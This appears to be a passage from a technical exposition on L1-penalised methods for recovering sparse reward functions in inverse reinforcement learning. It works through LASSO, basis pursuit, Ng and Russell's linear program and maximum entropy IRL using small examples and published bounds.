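In the five-feature example, a weight of −(1 − λ/2) on feature 2 and zero on the rest passes this test for any λ below 2. It leaves r = (λ/2, λ/2). The product of r with feature 2's column is −λ, as required, and its products with the other columns are λ/2 or −λ/2. With λ = 0.1 the estimated weight is −0.95, so LASSO selects the right feature but understates the expert's dislike of it by 5%.

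### A false feature without any noise

LASSO can select an irrelevant feature even when solving the linear equations directly would recover the weights. Suppose three comparisons of three features give a matrix A with columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The columns have length 1 to within 0.05% and are linearly independent, so Aw = y has only one solution. Let the true weights be 1, 1 and 0, so that y = (1, 1, 0).

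If LASSO kept only the two true features, soft-thresholding would set both weights to 1 − λ and leave r = (λ, λ, 0). The false feature's product with r would then be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ, which is over the limit of λ however small λ is. The false feature therefore gets a weight:

| Penalty λ | True feature 1 | True feature 2 | False feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
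| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The false feature enters first as λ falls, and its weight returns to zero only at λ = 0, so no positive value of λ selects exactly the two true features. This happens even without measurement noise. Shrinking the true weights leaves part of each true feature's effect unexplained, and the false feature resembles both unexplained parts. For example, if a cyclist minds only traffic and hills, engine noise could still get a weight because it is worse in traffic and on hills.

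The general rule is Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition. Let A_S contain the columns of the true features. For each false feature j, the condition requires

|a_jᵀ A_S (A_Sᵀ A_S)⁻¹ sign(w_S)| < 1.

In words, we take the combination of true columns closest to the false column, multiply each coefficient by the sign of its true weight, and add the results. In the example the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the true weights had been 1 and −1, the sum would have been zero and LASSO would have dropped the false feature. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 noisy observations and a false feature that was two thirds of each true feature plus some noise. With true weights of 2 and 3, LASSO selected the false feature first and never dropped it, but with weights of −2 and 3, a suitable penalty removed it.

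Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed list of features, the condition is almost exactly what LASSO needs to find the right support as the data grow. When it fails, more data of the same kind will not help. To see how often it holds, they drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each combination of list length and number of true features:

| Candidate features | Condition holds if 1 in 8 matters | Condition holds if 1 in 4 matters |
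|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 44.9% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 68.6% | 4.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

These figures give the number of true features, k, as a share of the d features in the list, so k rises with d. With one true feature and columns of equal length, the condition holds for any list in which no two columns are perfectly correlated. It also holds whenever all pairwise correlations are below 1/(2k − 1), but that limit is only about 0.11 for five true features.

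Zhao and Yu discuss a remedy that uses LASSO only to shortlist features and then searches every subset of the shortlist. In the three-feature example, this would find the right answer, because the two true features fit the data perfectly by themselves and no other pair does.

### The choice of units

The number of non-zero weights does not depend on the units of the features, but the sum of their absolute values does. If the observer records feature 2 in units three times as large, its counts fall to a third and the weight that explains the same behaviour changes from −1 to −3. The sum for "dislikes feature 2" is now 3, while the sum for "likes features 3 and 5" is still 2. Basis pursuit will then return the second explanation, or another with the same sum that shares the weight with features 1 and 4. The sparsest explanation is still "dislikes feature 2", so the L1 substitute and the exhaustive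 search give different results here.

The cyclist gives a starker case. Her log-odds for the canal path supply a single equation,

0.9w_length − 1.9w_traffic − 0.9w_hill + 1.9w_shade = 4.8.

With one equation, the solution with the smallest total absolute weight puts all the weight on a feature with the largest coefficient. That means either a dislike of traffic or a liking for shade, each with a weight of about 2.5. But if the observer measures length in units of 100 metres, its coefficient becomes 9, and the solution becomes a liking for long rides, with a weight of 0.53 per 100 metres, even though the cyclist's true weight on length is negative.

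The usual precaution is to rescale every column to the same length before applying the penalty, which removes the dependence on units. In the five-feature example, rescaling makes the penalty for "dislikes feature 2" √2, or about 1.4, which is still less than 2. The penalty is still not neutral, because a column's length depends on which comparisons the data contain. A feature that seldom differs between the expert's options has a short column, and rescaling reduces the penalty for using that feature. Rescaling also does not guarantee the irrepresentable condition. In the three-feature example, the false feature's column already had the same length as the true ones, and LASSO would have dropped it only if it had been shorter by at least a sixth.

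### Random measurements and feature counts

The most encouraging results concern random matrices. Wainwright showed in 2009 that if the entries of A are drawn independently from a bell curve, LASSO needs about 2k log(d − k) rows to find the support with high probability, where the logarithm is natural. The non-zero weights must also be large enough to stand out from any noise. With noticeably fewer rows, LASSO fails with high probability. For five true features out of 200, the threshold is about 53 rows, roughly five times the number that identifies the weights in principle. Doubling the list to 400 features raises the threshold only to 60, so with random measurements, a long list of candidate features would require few extra rows.

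Basis pursuit has a similar guarantee, which rests on the restricted isometry property. A matrix has this property of order k if it roughly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector x:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖².

According to Kutyniok, basis pursuit recovers all k-sparse vectors if the restricted isometry property holds for all 2k-sparse vectors with δ below 0.473, and random matrices satisfy this condition with a number of rows proportional to k log(d/k). If δ is slightly smaller and the reward is only approximately sparse, the error is at most a constant times the sum of the neglected small weights, divided by √k.

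Feature counts from behaviour do not look like independent draws. The features describe the same world, in which busy roads are also noisy and canals are flat. Lists that include powers of the state variables, like the one that Baimukashev and colleagues build, are worse. If a state variable x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the difference in x between two random states has a correlation of 0.97 with the difference in x². Two columns of equal length with that correlation already force δ up to 0.97, so the guarantee for basis pursuit is lost even for k = 1. (Basis pursuit may still succeed, since the restricted isometry property is sufficient and not necessary.)

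The expert's surroundings also determine which comparisons are available. A feature that none of her available actions affects has a column of zeros, and two features that every action changes together have proportional columns. Drawing trajectories at random does not fix this, because the columns stay zero or proportional whichever rows are drawn. Kutyniok notes that most applications of compressed sensing share the problem, since they impose a matrix with a particular structure. An experimenter who can place the expert in new surroundings has more control over the comparisons. For an observer of existing behaviour, Wainwright's threshold is a benchmark for favourable conditions, not a forecast.

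### When only the signs are known

An optimal expert's choices give only the inequalities Aw ≥ 0, which is less information than any of these results assume. In signal processing, recovering a sparse vector w from only the signs of the entries of Aw is called one-bit compressed sensing.

Signs don't determine the scale of the weights, so the observer can recover at most their direction. Ahsen and Vidyasagar (2018), in *An Approach to One-Bit Compressed Sensing Based on Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, describe getting around this by adding a known number to each product before taking the sign. For a reward, that number could be a payment. If the cyclist refuses 4 euros to take the main road but accepts 5, the difference in value between her routes lies between 4 and 5 euros.

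Sparsity also narrows down the answer less when we have only inequalities. Suppose the expert in the five-feature example is optimal and always takes her usual route. The inequalities are w₁ − w₂ + w₅ ≥ 0 and −w₂ + w₃ − w₄ ≥ 0. An expert who cares about only one feature satisfies both if she likes feature 1, 3 or 5, or dislikes feature 2 or 4. The inequalities therefore leave five explanations with a single non-zero weight, whereas exact log-odds left one.

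Finitely many signs usually leave a region of possible directions, and Ahsen and Vidyasagar quote a bound on its size for random bell-curve rows. With probability at least 1 − η, any two k-sparse vectors of length 1 that agree on all the signs lie within ε of each other if

m ≥ (2/ε)(2k log d + 4k log(17/ε) + log(1/η)).

For five features out of 200, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 3,200 signs, and halving the error raises it to about 7,000. Ten exact measurements of the same random kind would leave no error. Fewer signs than the bound may be enough, but the error still falls only gradually as signs are added.

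Finding a k-sparse vector that matches all the signs is again NP-hard. The L1 substitute has to be modified, because minimising the sum of absolute weights subject to Aw ≥ 0 returns the zero vector. One solution is to require the products a_i·w, where a_i is now a row of A, to add up to m, which excludes zero and keeps the problem a linear program. The known guarantee for this method is much weaker, because the number of signs it requires grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving the error could take 32 times as many.

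Identifying the support can be harder than approximating the direction. Zhang (2018), in *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces*, cites a result of Acharya and colleagues that a single fixed set needs roughly k² log d sign measurements to reveal the support of every k-sparse vector. About k log d measurements are enough if the set only has to work, with high probability, for one unknown vector.

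Zhang also compares learners who receive their comparisons with learners who can design them. A learner who can put any comparison to the expert needs a number of signs that grows only with k(log d + log(1/ε)), apart from smaller factors, because each new question can probe the part of the region still in doubt. A robot that asks a person to choose between two trajectories of its own design is close to this position, while an observer of the cyclist is limited to the roads the town already has.

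## L1 methods when the expert's policy is known

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the case where the observer knows an optimal expert's action in every state, and so has every inequality on the reward that the expert's choices can supply. It also assumes that the observer knows the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of each next state. The reward may be any list of numbers, one per state, so each state is in effect its own candidate feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. With N states there are d = N features, and a sparse reward vector is zero in most states.

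### The Bellman inequalities

Let R be the list of N rewards and V the list of state values under the expert's policy. Let P* be the N by N matrix whose row s gives the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts in state s. Row s of P_b gives the same probabilities for some other action b. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

V = R + γP*V, which gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R,

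where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a higher expected value, so P*V ≥ P_bV for every b. Substituting for V gives the Bellman inequalities,

(P* − P_b)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Each row f(s,b) of the matrix on the left is the difference between the expert's expected discounted visits to each state after her own action and after b. Up to a factor of γ, this row equals the difference in feature expectations, μ(s,a) − μ(s,b), that forms a row of the measurement matrix. The product f(s,b)·R is the margin by which her action beats b. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, prove the version for rewards that also depend on the action, which adds the difference in immediate reward to each margin.

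For a small example, suppose a bridge, a lock and a café lie in that order along a towpath. At each step a walker moves one place towards the café or one place back, and at either end, trying to go further leaves her where she is. She always walks to the café and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, her margins over the alternative are:

- at the bridge: −R_bridge + 0.1R_lock + 0.9R_café
- at the lock: −R_bridge − 0.9R_lock + 1.9R_café
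- at the café: −R_lock + R_café

R = 0 makes all three margins zero, which satisfies the inequalities. The coefficients in each margin sum to zero, so any constant reward fits equally well. As in one-bit compressed sensing, minimising the L1 norm subject to these inequalities alone would return R = 0 for every expert.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell avoid the zero reward by looking for one that separates the expert's actions clearly from the next-best ones. Their program is

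maximise Σ_s min_b f(s,b)·R − λ‖R‖₁
subject to f(s,b)·R ≥ 0 for every s and b, and |R_s| ≤ R_max for every s.

The minimum picks out the next-best action in each state. The bound R_max is necessary because doubling R doubles both the margins and the penalty, so any reward with a positive score could otherwise be scaled up indefinitely. Adding one variable per state for the smallest margin turns the problem into a linear program.

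In the towpath example, the margins add up to −2R_bridge − 1.8R_lock + 3.8R_café. With R_max = 1, the solutions are:

| Penalty λ | Bridge | Lock | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ grows, fewer states have a reward, until none does. Unlike LASSO, the program does not shrink the rewards gradually, because a reward with a positive score always does better at the largest size that R_max allows. The observer therefore learns little about the walker from the sizes of the rewards. The observer also has to choose a row of the table without help from the data. If the walker dislikes the bridge as much as she likes the café, only a λ between 1.8 and 2 gives the right answer, but her policy is the same under the first three rows.

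Choi and Kim changed one part of the objective by adding up the margins over all the alternative actions instead of taking the smallest, because the original may fail when there are several optimal policies. If the expert has two optimal actions in a state, the smallest margin there is zero under her true reward, however bad the other actions are.

### Choosing λ automatically

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, return to this program because it is convex, so any local optimum a solver finds is also the best solution. Their intended uses are in neuroscience and psychology, where later experiments may depend on the estimated reward and researchers must be able to reproduce it. They implement the program as a short script for CVXPY, a Python package that lets users write a convex problem almost as they would on paper.

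They also prove that R = 0 is optimal whenever λ is at or above a threshold, λ_max. This threshold equals the largest sum of next-best margins that any reward with ‖R‖₁ = 1 can achieve. If λ is above it, the penalty on any non-zero reward exceeds the sum of its margins, so R = 0 scores higher. On the towpath, the best such reward is all on the café, and λ_max is 3.8.

Zhu and colleagues propose setting λ just below the threshold to get what they call the simplest reward. Their script finds this point by bisection, solving the problem for a λ in the middle of an interval, keeping the upper half if the solution is non-zero and the lower half if it is zero, and repeating. On the towpath, this would return a reward at the café alone, whether or not the walker also dislikes the bridge. The procedure replaces choosing λ by hand with a fixed preference for simplicity. This makes the result reproducible,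 but the preference is not evidence about the expert.

The bisection script also restricts rewards to non-negative values, which makes it hard to express a penalty on a few states with a sparse reward. If an expert only wants to avoid one state, her reward could be −1 there and 0 elsewhere. Adding 1 everywhere makes this reward non-negative and preserves the margins, but the result is non-zero in every state except the one she avoids.

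In a test on a 16 by 16 grid, the agent had five actions and a 10% chance of moving at random. With λ = 2, the program took 1.65 seconds and recovered a reward whose cosine similarity to the true one was 0.85 (1 means the same direction). The best policy under that reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so the other 6% must be ties or rounding errors. Ng and Russell's program allows ties because it only requires the margins to be at least zero.

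Zhu and colleagues also extend the program to an expert who changes goals. A single reward may then not explain all her choices, and the program tends to return zero. They therefore cut the record at each change of goal and solve a separate problem for each segment, restricted to the states visited in it. They simulated a snake chasing a reward that jumped to a random square of a 48 by 48 grid whenever the snake reached it. Over 2,022 actions and 48 changes of location, the square with the largest estimated reward was always the right one. The test was easy, however, because the program was given the times when the reward moved. The snake is on the rewarded square at each of those times, so the last square of each segment is the rewarded one.

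### Features in place of states

Learning a separate reward for each state is impractical when there are very many states and impossible when there are infinitely many. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore represents the reward as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are the candidate features. Every margin is then linear in the weights, so the problem is still a linear program.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list the other changes. The program can't include a constraint for each of infinitely many states, so it uses a sample of them. A short list of features may also be unable to express a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, so the program penalises negative margins instead of forbidding them. A margin of x counts as x if it is positive and 2x if it is negative. Choi and Kim note that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically.

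This version has no L1 penalty and only requires each weight to lie between −1 and 1. The permitted weights form a box, and unlike at the corners of the L1 diamond, no weight is zero at the box's corners. An observer with 200 candidate features would have to add an L1 penalty, λ‖w‖₁, to the objective, which keeps the program linear but brings back the problem of choosing λ.

### Three geometric cases

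An observer who knows the expert's policy may still have to estimate the dynamics from data. An action that is slightly better than the alternative under the estimated dynamics may be worse under the true ones. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) worked out when the recovered reward still makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics.

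Each row f(s,b) can be treated as a point in N-dimensional space. A reward R explains the policy if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to R, or on the plane itself. Whether such a plane exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

| Position of the origin | Rewards that explain the policy |
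|---|---|
| Inside the hull | None except constant rewards |
| On the boundary of the hull | Some, but all of them leave ties |
| Outside the hull | Infinitely many, some of which make every expert action strictly best |

Komanduru and Honorio say the first case has no non-zero solution, but non-zero constant rewards are solutions. The entries of every f(s,b) add up to zero, so all the points lie in a subspace of dimension N − 1, and "inside" must mean inside relative to that subspace.

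The boundary case arises if the walker can also stand still but paces forever between the bridge and the lock. For her pacing to be optimal, moving must be at least as good as staying at both places. The two places therefore have equal value, and no reward can make moving strictly better than standing still. Even an arbitrarily small error in the estimated dynamics can move the origin inside or outside the hull, so no finite amount of data guarantees a correct answer.

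Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that the origin lies outside. They call a problem β-strictly separable, for β > 0, if some reward R* with ‖R*‖₁ = 1 makes every margin at least β. In the original towpath problem, β can be as high as 0.91.

### Requiring every margin to be at least 1

Their program, which they present as a form of support vector machine (a standard method for separating two sets of points with the widest possible gap), is

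minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to f̂(s,b)·R ≥ 1 for every s and b,

where f̂ is the row computed from the estimated dynamics. A reward of zero violates every constraint, as does any constant reward. The choice of 1 only fixes the scale, and there is no λ to choose.

Even with exact dynamics, the program does not always return the sparsest reward. On the towpath, a reward at the café alone would have to be 1.11 to give a margin of 1 at the bridge. The program instead returns 1 for the café and −0.1 for the bridge, because their absolute values sum to only 1.10. Per unit of absolute value, a penalty at the bridge raises the weakest margin more than a larger reward at the café does. If the walker cares only about the café, the program has added the bridge as a false feature.

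The guarantee concerns the policy, and its proof is short. Suppose every entry of every f̂(s,b) is within ε of its true value, where ε < β, and let R̂ be the program's solution.

1. Replacing f̂ with f changes a margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute rewards. The estimated margins are at least 1, so the true ones are at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁.
2. To bound ‖R̂‖₁, consider the reward R*/(β − ε). The margins of R* are at least β under the true dynamics and so at least β − ε under the estimated ones. Dividing by β − ε raises them to at least 1, so this reward satisfies the constraints. Its L1 norm is 1/(β − ε), and the program's solution has the smallest norm of all, so ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).
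3. Every true margin is therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is zero or more as long as ε ≤ β/2.

An error of up to half of β thus leaves the expert's policy optimal, and an error of a third of β leaves every true margin at ½ or more, which also rules out ties. The proof uses the L1 norm to limit how far small errors in individual entries can add up, and it would work just as well if R* had no zeros.

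An observer usually does not know β, but can use the first step of the proof as a check. If an upper bound on ε is available and ε‖R̂‖₁ is at most 1, the policy is optimal under the true dynamics. A solution with very large rewards suggests that the margins are too small for the data.

### The number of samples

The remaining question is how much data makes ε small enough. Let K be the number of actions and M the number of samples used to estimate the dynamics. Let B be the largest number of states to which one action can lead from any one state. In the conference version of their paper, Komanduru and Honorio prove that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

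M ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · [((B − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4NK/δ),

where α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching any given state in one step from the starting state. (Their own notation differs: n is the number of states, k the number of actions, m the number of samples and d the number of possible next states.)

The preprint has N in place of B, so its bound grows with N² instead of B². The difference is large when each action has few possible outcomes. With 200 states, five possible next states per action and γ = 0.9, the conference bound is about 1,500 times smaller.

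The assumption about α cancels some of this improvement. If the starting state can lead to every state in one step, B equals N and the two bounds are the same. The new bound is smaller only if the recordings cover the states in another way, such as by starting at random places. Even then, the probabilities of the N states sum to 1, so α is at most 1/N and the bound has an extra factor of at least N. Komanduru and Honorio omit this factor when they summarise the result as growing with B² log(NK)/β².

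The discount factor has an even larger effect. For five states with B = 5, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by about 70,000 if β stays the same.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how few samples any method could manage with. They constructed a family of two-action problems with very similar dynamics, in which a reward that works for one problem fails for all the others. A method that cannot tell from the data which problem it faces will often pick the wrong reward. Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess among alternatives from limited information, then shows that every method fails at least half the time if M is below a number of order

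log N/(N²β²).

When β is as large as the construction allows, roughly 1/√(2N³), the lower bound is of order N log N. Both bounds grow with 1/β², so halving β, the thinnest margin, quadruples them. But if an action can lead to any state, the bounds differ by a factor of about N⁴, even ignoring α. For seven states and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples. The upper bound is about 19 million even without its constants and α, so the true requirement could be anywhere in a wide range.

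### Experiments on small random problems

The 2019 experiments used 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and 30 more with seven of each. In all 60, γ was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. Each action usually led to one of a few likely states and occasionally to another state. Komanduru and Honorio estimated the dynamics from trajectories with random starting states and random actions, then gave the same estimates to their own program and to Ng and Russell's. A trial counted as a success if the resulting reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics.

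Their program's success rate reached 100% shortly after the sample count they derive from the theorem, which they state only up to constants. Ignoring the constants, that count is about 8 million for five states. Ng and Russell's program performed much worse. One likely reason is that it maximises the sum of the margins, so it can leave one state with a margin of zero if that widens the margins elsewhere, and estimation error can then make the zero margin negative.

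The conference version also tests three other methods on the seven-state problems, and none of them came close either. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning estimates a probability distribution over rewards, and Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning allows the reward to be a nonlinear function of features. Multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning seeks a policy whose value is close to the expert's, so it can succeed at that and still fail a test that requires the expert's exact action to be optimal in every state. In the 2021 simulations, all five methods succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound.

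These results support the theorem in a narrow setting. At γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only a hundredth of its value, so the experiments hardly test long-term planning. The test for success is also lenient, since a reward of zero would pass it. Komanduru and Honorio's program cannot return zero, but the test still would not distinguish a reward close to the true one from any other that explains the policy.

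### A correct policy with the wrong reward

The theorem has the same limitation, because it guarantees only a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. If the walker's true reward is 1 at the café and zero elsewhere, the program would still converge to 1 for the café and −0.1 for the bridge, even with unlimited data. Better estimates of the dynamics remove the error the theorem addresses, but not the false bridge feature.

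In the experiments, the samples came from an agent choosing actions at random, not from demonstrations, and the observer already knew what the expert does in every state. M therefore measures how long to explore the environment and cannot be used to estimate n, the number of expert trajectories an observer needs.

Komanduru and Honorio suggest basis functions as future work, and the three-step proof also works for them. The observer multiplies each row f(s,b) by the table of feature values and minimises ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖R‖₁. The condition is again that no entry of the resulting rows has an error greater than β/2. Adding candidate features cannot lower the best available β, because the program can give them zero weight. So for a given ε, adding irrelevant features makes it no harder to guarantee an optimal policy, and may make it easier. But finding the right support becomes harder, since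 each added feature is another possible explanation for the same behaviour.

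## L1 methods when only trajectories are observed

A few trajectories rarely show what the expert does in every state, so the observer lacks most of the Bellman inequalities. But the trajectories give an estimate of her feature expectations. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits reward weights so that a softmax expert would have those feature expectations. Adding an L1 penalty allows for errors in the estimate and sets many weights to zero.

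### Matching the demonstrated averages

Let x(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory τ, and let μ̂ be their average over the n demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories have μ̂ as their feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would build in a preference that the averages do not support. If actions have deterministic outcomes, this distribution has the softmax form

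p_w(τ) = exp(w·x(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·x(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The weights that match the averages minimise

log Z(w) − w·μ̂,

which is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Its derivative with respect to w_j is μ_j(w) − μ̂_j, where μ(w) stands for the feature expectations under p_w. The derivatives are therefore all zero exactly when the model reproduces every demonstrated average. The second derivatives are the covariances of the feature counts, which makes the loss convex.

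Exact matching is a poor target when there are few demonstrations. If all 20 of the cyclist's recorded rides follow the canal, only infinite weights reproduce the averages. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, use the same kind of model to map where a species lives from its recorded locations, often a hundred or fewer. They note that sample averages almost never equal the true expectations, so even the true distribution does not satisfy the constraints. The model overfits more as the number of features grows.

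### A tolerance for each feature is a charge on its weight

The obvious remedy is to let each feature expectation miss the demonstrated average by a small amount ε_j. The problem becomes

maximise the entropy of p subject to |μ̂_j − μ_j(p)| ≤ ε_j for every j.

This is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the weights, and the derivation takes three steps.

1. Each constraint has two halves, since the model's average may be too low or too high. Attach a multiplier a_j ≥ 0 to the first half and b_j ≥ 0 to the second. With H(p) for the entropy, the Lagrangian is H(p) + Σ(a_j − b_j)(μ_j(p) − μ̂_j) + Σε_j(a_j + b_j).
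2. Let w_j = a_j − b_j. The dual problem minimises over the multipliers, and for a given w_j the smallest possible value of a_j + b_j is |w_j|, with one of the two multipliers at zero.
3. For fixed w, the softmax distribution p_w maximises H(p) + w·μ(p), and the maximum is log Z(w).

What remains is to minimise

log Z(w) − w·μ̂ + Σε_j|w_j|.

Dudík and colleagues credit this correspondence to Kazama and Tsujii (2003). If every ε_j equals λ, the penalty is the same as in LASSO, but it is applied to the likelihood instead of the squared error.

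When actions have random outcomes, the observer maximises the entropy of the expert's choices but not of the outcomes, which the expert does not control. The starting state's value to a softmax expert then replaces log Z(w), and the same three steps apply.

### When a weight stays at zero

Let g_j = μ̂_j − μ_j(w) be the gap for feature j. At the solution, g_j equals ε_j if w_j is positive and −ε_j if w_j is negative. If w_j is zero, g_j can lie anywhere between −ε_j and ε_j. A feature therefore gets no weight if the other features reproduce its average to within the tolerance. If random behaviour is within the tolerance for every feature, all the weights are zero. With a common penalty λ, this happens once λ reaches the largest absolute gap at w = 0.

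Dudík and colleagues note that if the solution is unique, a zero weight generally remains zero when the averages or tolerances change slightly. They also analyse a smooth approximation to the L1 penalty, which suits some optimisation methods better but loses this property.

For the cyclist's 20 canal rides and λ = 0.1, let q be the model's probability of the canal path. The gaps for length, traffic, hill and shade are (1 − q) times 0.9, −1.9, −0.9 and 1.9. The gaps for traffic and shade shrink to the tolerance of 0.1 at q = 0.947. Length and hill get zero weight because their gaps are then only 0.047 in size. The weights are now finite, but as with basis pursuit, a dislike of traffic alone or a liking for shade alone fits equally well, with a weight of size 1.52 in either case.

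### The proximal gradient algorithm

A proximal gradient method alternates a gradient step on the likelihood with soft-thresholding, as in LASSO. The observer computes μ̂ once, sets w = 0, and repeats these steps for a given penalty:

1. Solve the forward problem, which means finding the softmax policy for the current weights. If there are too many states for an exact solution, approximate it by sampling.
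2. Compute that policy's feature expectations μ(w) and the gaps g = μ̂ − μ(w).
3. Take a gradient step of size η to z = w + ηg.
4. Soft-threshold each z_j by ηε_j to get the new weights.
5. Stop when the gaps satisfy the conditions for a solution.

To choose λ, the observer starts at a value large enough to make every weight zero and lowers it in stages, using each solution to start the next fit. The observer then picks the λ whose weights give held-out trajectories the highest likelihood.

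The earlier choice among three routes gives a small example with more features than demonstrations. The true weights are −1 for feature 2 and zero for the other four. Suppose the observer records four choices, in which the expert takes her usual route twice and each alternative once. At w = 0 the model gives each route a probability of one third. With λ = 0.1 and η = 1, the first update is:

| Feature | Demonstrated average | Model average | Gap | New weight |
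|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0 |

The next two updates move the weight on feature 2 to −0.12 and −0.16, and it settles at −0.29. The other weights stay at zero. A step size of 1 is safe here because the variance of the feature counts is at most 1 in every direction. The method selects the right feature but greatly underestimates the size of its weight. The penalty accounts for only part of this, since without it the same four choices would give −0.69.

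The record above had an 18% chance of occurring, but the expert had a 16% chance of producing a less helpful one, in which she takes her usual route three times, alternative P once and alternative Q never. With that record and λ = 0.1, the weight on feature 2 is −0.96, but the solution also contains a liking for feature 3 or a dislike of feature 4, with a total weight of 0.92. This false preference fits the absence of Q from the record, which was due to chance.

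A larger penalty would remove it. Any λ from 0.25 up to 0.42 selects feature 2 alone for the second record, but any λ of 0.17 or more selects nothing for the first. No single value works for both, so the observer has to choose λ from the data.

### Choosing the penalty from few demonstrations

Held-out likelihood measures how well the weights predict, not whether they have the correct support. A penalty large enough to remove every false feature also shrinks the true weights, which makes predictions worse, so the λ that predicts best may be small enough to keep some false features. With only four demonstrations, leaving one out also discards a quarter of the data.

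Dudík and colleagues use a different tolerance for each feature, ε_j = ε₀σ_j/√n, where σ_j is the standard deviation of feature j in the sample and ε₀ is the one constant to tune. A feature whose average is more uncertain therefore has a larger tolerance. This is equivalent to dividing each feature by its standard deviation and using the same penalty for all features.

The rule fails if every demonstration is the same. After 20 identical rides, every σ_j is zero, so there is no penalty and the weights are infinite again. Dudík and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem that adds terms to keep each tolerance above zero.

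A penalty set from theory alone is very cautious. For d features between 0 and 1 and n demonstrations, the simplest guarantee sets every tolerance to √(ln(2d/δ)/(2n)), which keeps all d averages within tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ. With 200 features, 20 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.47, nearly half the range of each feature.

### What each step costs

Almost all the computation goes into the forward problem. Suppose a task has 10,000 states, four actions in each, and five possible next states per action. One sweep through the state values takes about 200,000 multiplications. At γ = 0.9, reducing the initial error by a factor of a million takes about 131 sweeps, or 26 million multiplications. Computing how often the policy visits each state takes a similar number. Turning the visits into expectations for 200 features takes another 2 million, and soft-thresholding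 takes 200 simple operations.

A longer feature list therefore adds little computation to each update. But 100 updates at each of 20 penalties would require solving the forward problem 2,000 times. Dudík and colleagues change one weight at a time, which suits extremely long lists when updating the model's averages takes little computation. In inverse reinforcement learning, each change would require solving the forward problem again.

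Continuous movements usually rule out an exact solution. One option is to replace the sum over all trajectories with a sum over a fixed set of samples. For a single demonstration τ*, the loss becomes

log(1 + Σ_i exp(w·(x(τ_i) − x(τ*)))),

which is still convex in w, with or without an L1 penalty. But it compares the demonstration only with the samples, so the weights may favour some other trajectory that nobody sampled.

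Another option is to rerun a planner or reinforcement learning algorithm for each new w. If the planner stops at a locally optimal trajectory, the resulting gap is no longer the gradient of the convex loss. The updates may then settle on weights that do not minimise the loss, and two runs may give different supports. Generating new samples as the weights change has a similar effect, because each new set changes the loss.

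### Robot manipulation

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues took the first option in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013). Their path integral method samples trajectories around each demonstration and selects features with an L1 penalty, which keeps the problem convex. Each demonstration only has to be better than similar movements, not the best overall.

Kalakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to two problems. The first was to learn a cost function for choosing among the many sets of joint angles that can often put a robot arm's hand in the same place. The second was to learn a cost function for whole trajectories, and a motion planner then used it for grasping and manipulation. The Autonomous Motion Department's *inverse optimal control* page shows a person guiding the arm by hand, first into a preferred position for grasping a flashlight and then along a full path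 to the grasp. They report better results than earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. They judged the learned costs by performance, and the selected features can't be checked against true weights because hand-guided demonstrations don't provide any.

Local sampling can also produce zero weights that are not evidence of the person's preferences. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson, in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, used a path integral method to learn how much an expert minds pressing a probe against each of several soft objects. They note that if neither the demonstrations nor the samples around them touch an object, the data cannot determine its weight. With an L1 penalty, that weight would be exactly zero, the same as for an object the expert does not mind touching.

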